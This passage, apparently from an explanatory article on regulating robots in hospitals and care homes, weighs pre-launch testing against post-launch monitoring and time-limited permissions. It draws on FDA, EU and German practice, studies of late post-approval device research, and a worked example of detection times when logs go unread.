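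The rule also applies to separate questions about one robot. Tests of the example robot's stopping behaviour should come before launch, because a failure could break a patient's hip and the bench tests take a week. Studies of whether patients who use the robot go home sooner can wait until after launch.

A surgical robot's wrong cut in a knee can go unnoticed for months. With a detection time *d* that long, nearly any trial that can catch such errors is worth the delay. Engineers should test the robot on cadavers with the markers knocked out of place, and the first patients should have a scan soon after surgery to compare the implant's position with the plan. Those scans would also shorten the detection time from months to days. Registries should follow patients to learn whether the implants last 15 years, since it would be unreasonable to withhold the robot until that is known.

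A robot that clears clots from the brain is also dangerous, but its benefit *b* is large if patients would otherwise get no treatment. In that case, regulators could accept more doubt about how well the robot works, though they would still need good evidence of how often it tears a blood vessel.

Staff usually notice at once when a delivery robot hits someone, and a slow, light robot does limited damage. A few weeks of testing should be enough to show that it stops for a person with a walking frame, for someone lying on the floor, and when the network fails. Once the robot is in use, the hospital can learn about blocked corridors and late meals. Medicines are an exception, because it may be hours before anyone notices that the robot has delivered the wrong ones. The lock and the identity check must therefore be shown to work before use.

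A companion robot that only moves and makes sounds, such as a robotic seal, needs little more than checks of its battery, materials and hygiene before use. A robot that talks to residents needs more checks, even if its small motors pose little physical risk, because a resident with dementia may follow bad advice and never mention it. Before launch, testers could tell it, "I think I took my tablets twice", and check whether it calls for help. Emotional dependence takes months to develop, so a short trial won't find it. Before the robot arrives, the home should set a date for a later review of each resident.

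### Permission that expires

A regulator can combine the two approaches by granting permission for a limited time or on condition that the manufacturer completes a study. If permission expires automatically, the manufacturer has to show again that the robot is safe, and nobody else has to prove it is dangerous. The hospital's 90-day permission for ward 4 works this way.

Few regulators go that far. EU certificates last at most five years, although the European Commission's December 2025 proposal would remove that limit. Germany comes closer by listing some health apps for insurance coverage for a year while their makers collect evidence of benefit, and it can extend the trial period by up to another year. But this scheme controls payment, and the apps can already be on the market. US clearances normally don't expire. The FDA can attach study conditions to a premarket approval, and can order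 studies of some Class II and III devices whose failure could seriously harm patients. Lenz thinks the new forms of monitoring in the August paper may require new powers.

Studies promised for after approval are often finished late or done poorly. In JAMA in 2015, Vinay Rathi and colleagues examined 28 high-risk devices that the FDA had approved in 2010 and 2011. The agency had required 33 post-approval studies, and 6 were complete when the researchers checked a few years later. That count makes the record look worse than it is, because some of the studies are meant to run for many years. The US Government Accountability Office reported the same year that most of the unfinished studies it reviewed were making adequate progress.

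A study can also continue on schedule while losing contact with its patients. When the FDA approved silicone breast implants from Allergan and Mentor in 2006, it required each company to follow about 40,000 women for ten years. By 2011, Mentor had data on only 21% of its participants at three years, and Allergan had data on about 60% at two years. The women who stayed in touch may have differed from those who didn't, so even a large number of responses could be misleading. In 2019, the FDA sent warning letters to Mentor and Sientra, another manufacturer, over their required implant studies.

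A small chance that monitoring fails can change which option is best for the example robot. Suppose someone who reads the logs would find a fault after 10 days, but a faulty robot stays in use all year if nobody reads them. The average detection time is then 10 + 355*q* days, where *q* is the chance that nobody reads the logs. When *q* exceeds about 1.4%, the average passes 15 days and the 30-day trial becomes the better choice. Above about 23%, even the six-month wait is better. If *q* is 50%, the hospital should expect 7.38 harmful falls, slightly more than if it never used the robot.

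A regulator or hospital that allows early use should therefore have monitoring working before the first lift. For the example robot, that means testing the logs, naming the person who reads them and giving an outside reviewer direct access. Follow-up based on records of every stand also avoids much of the trouble with the implant studies, because patients don't have to fill in a questionnaire each year. The permission should cap the number of robots until the results arrive, so that the manufacturer can't earn most of its revenue before then.

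If a sound robot is withdrawn because its permission expired when the manufacturer filed a report late, patients go back to the higher risk of manual lifting. A better first penalty would be to ban new sales but let existing robots continue for 30 days, provided the logs are complete and show no sign of a fault. If the logs are missing too, the robots should stop on the day the permission ends.
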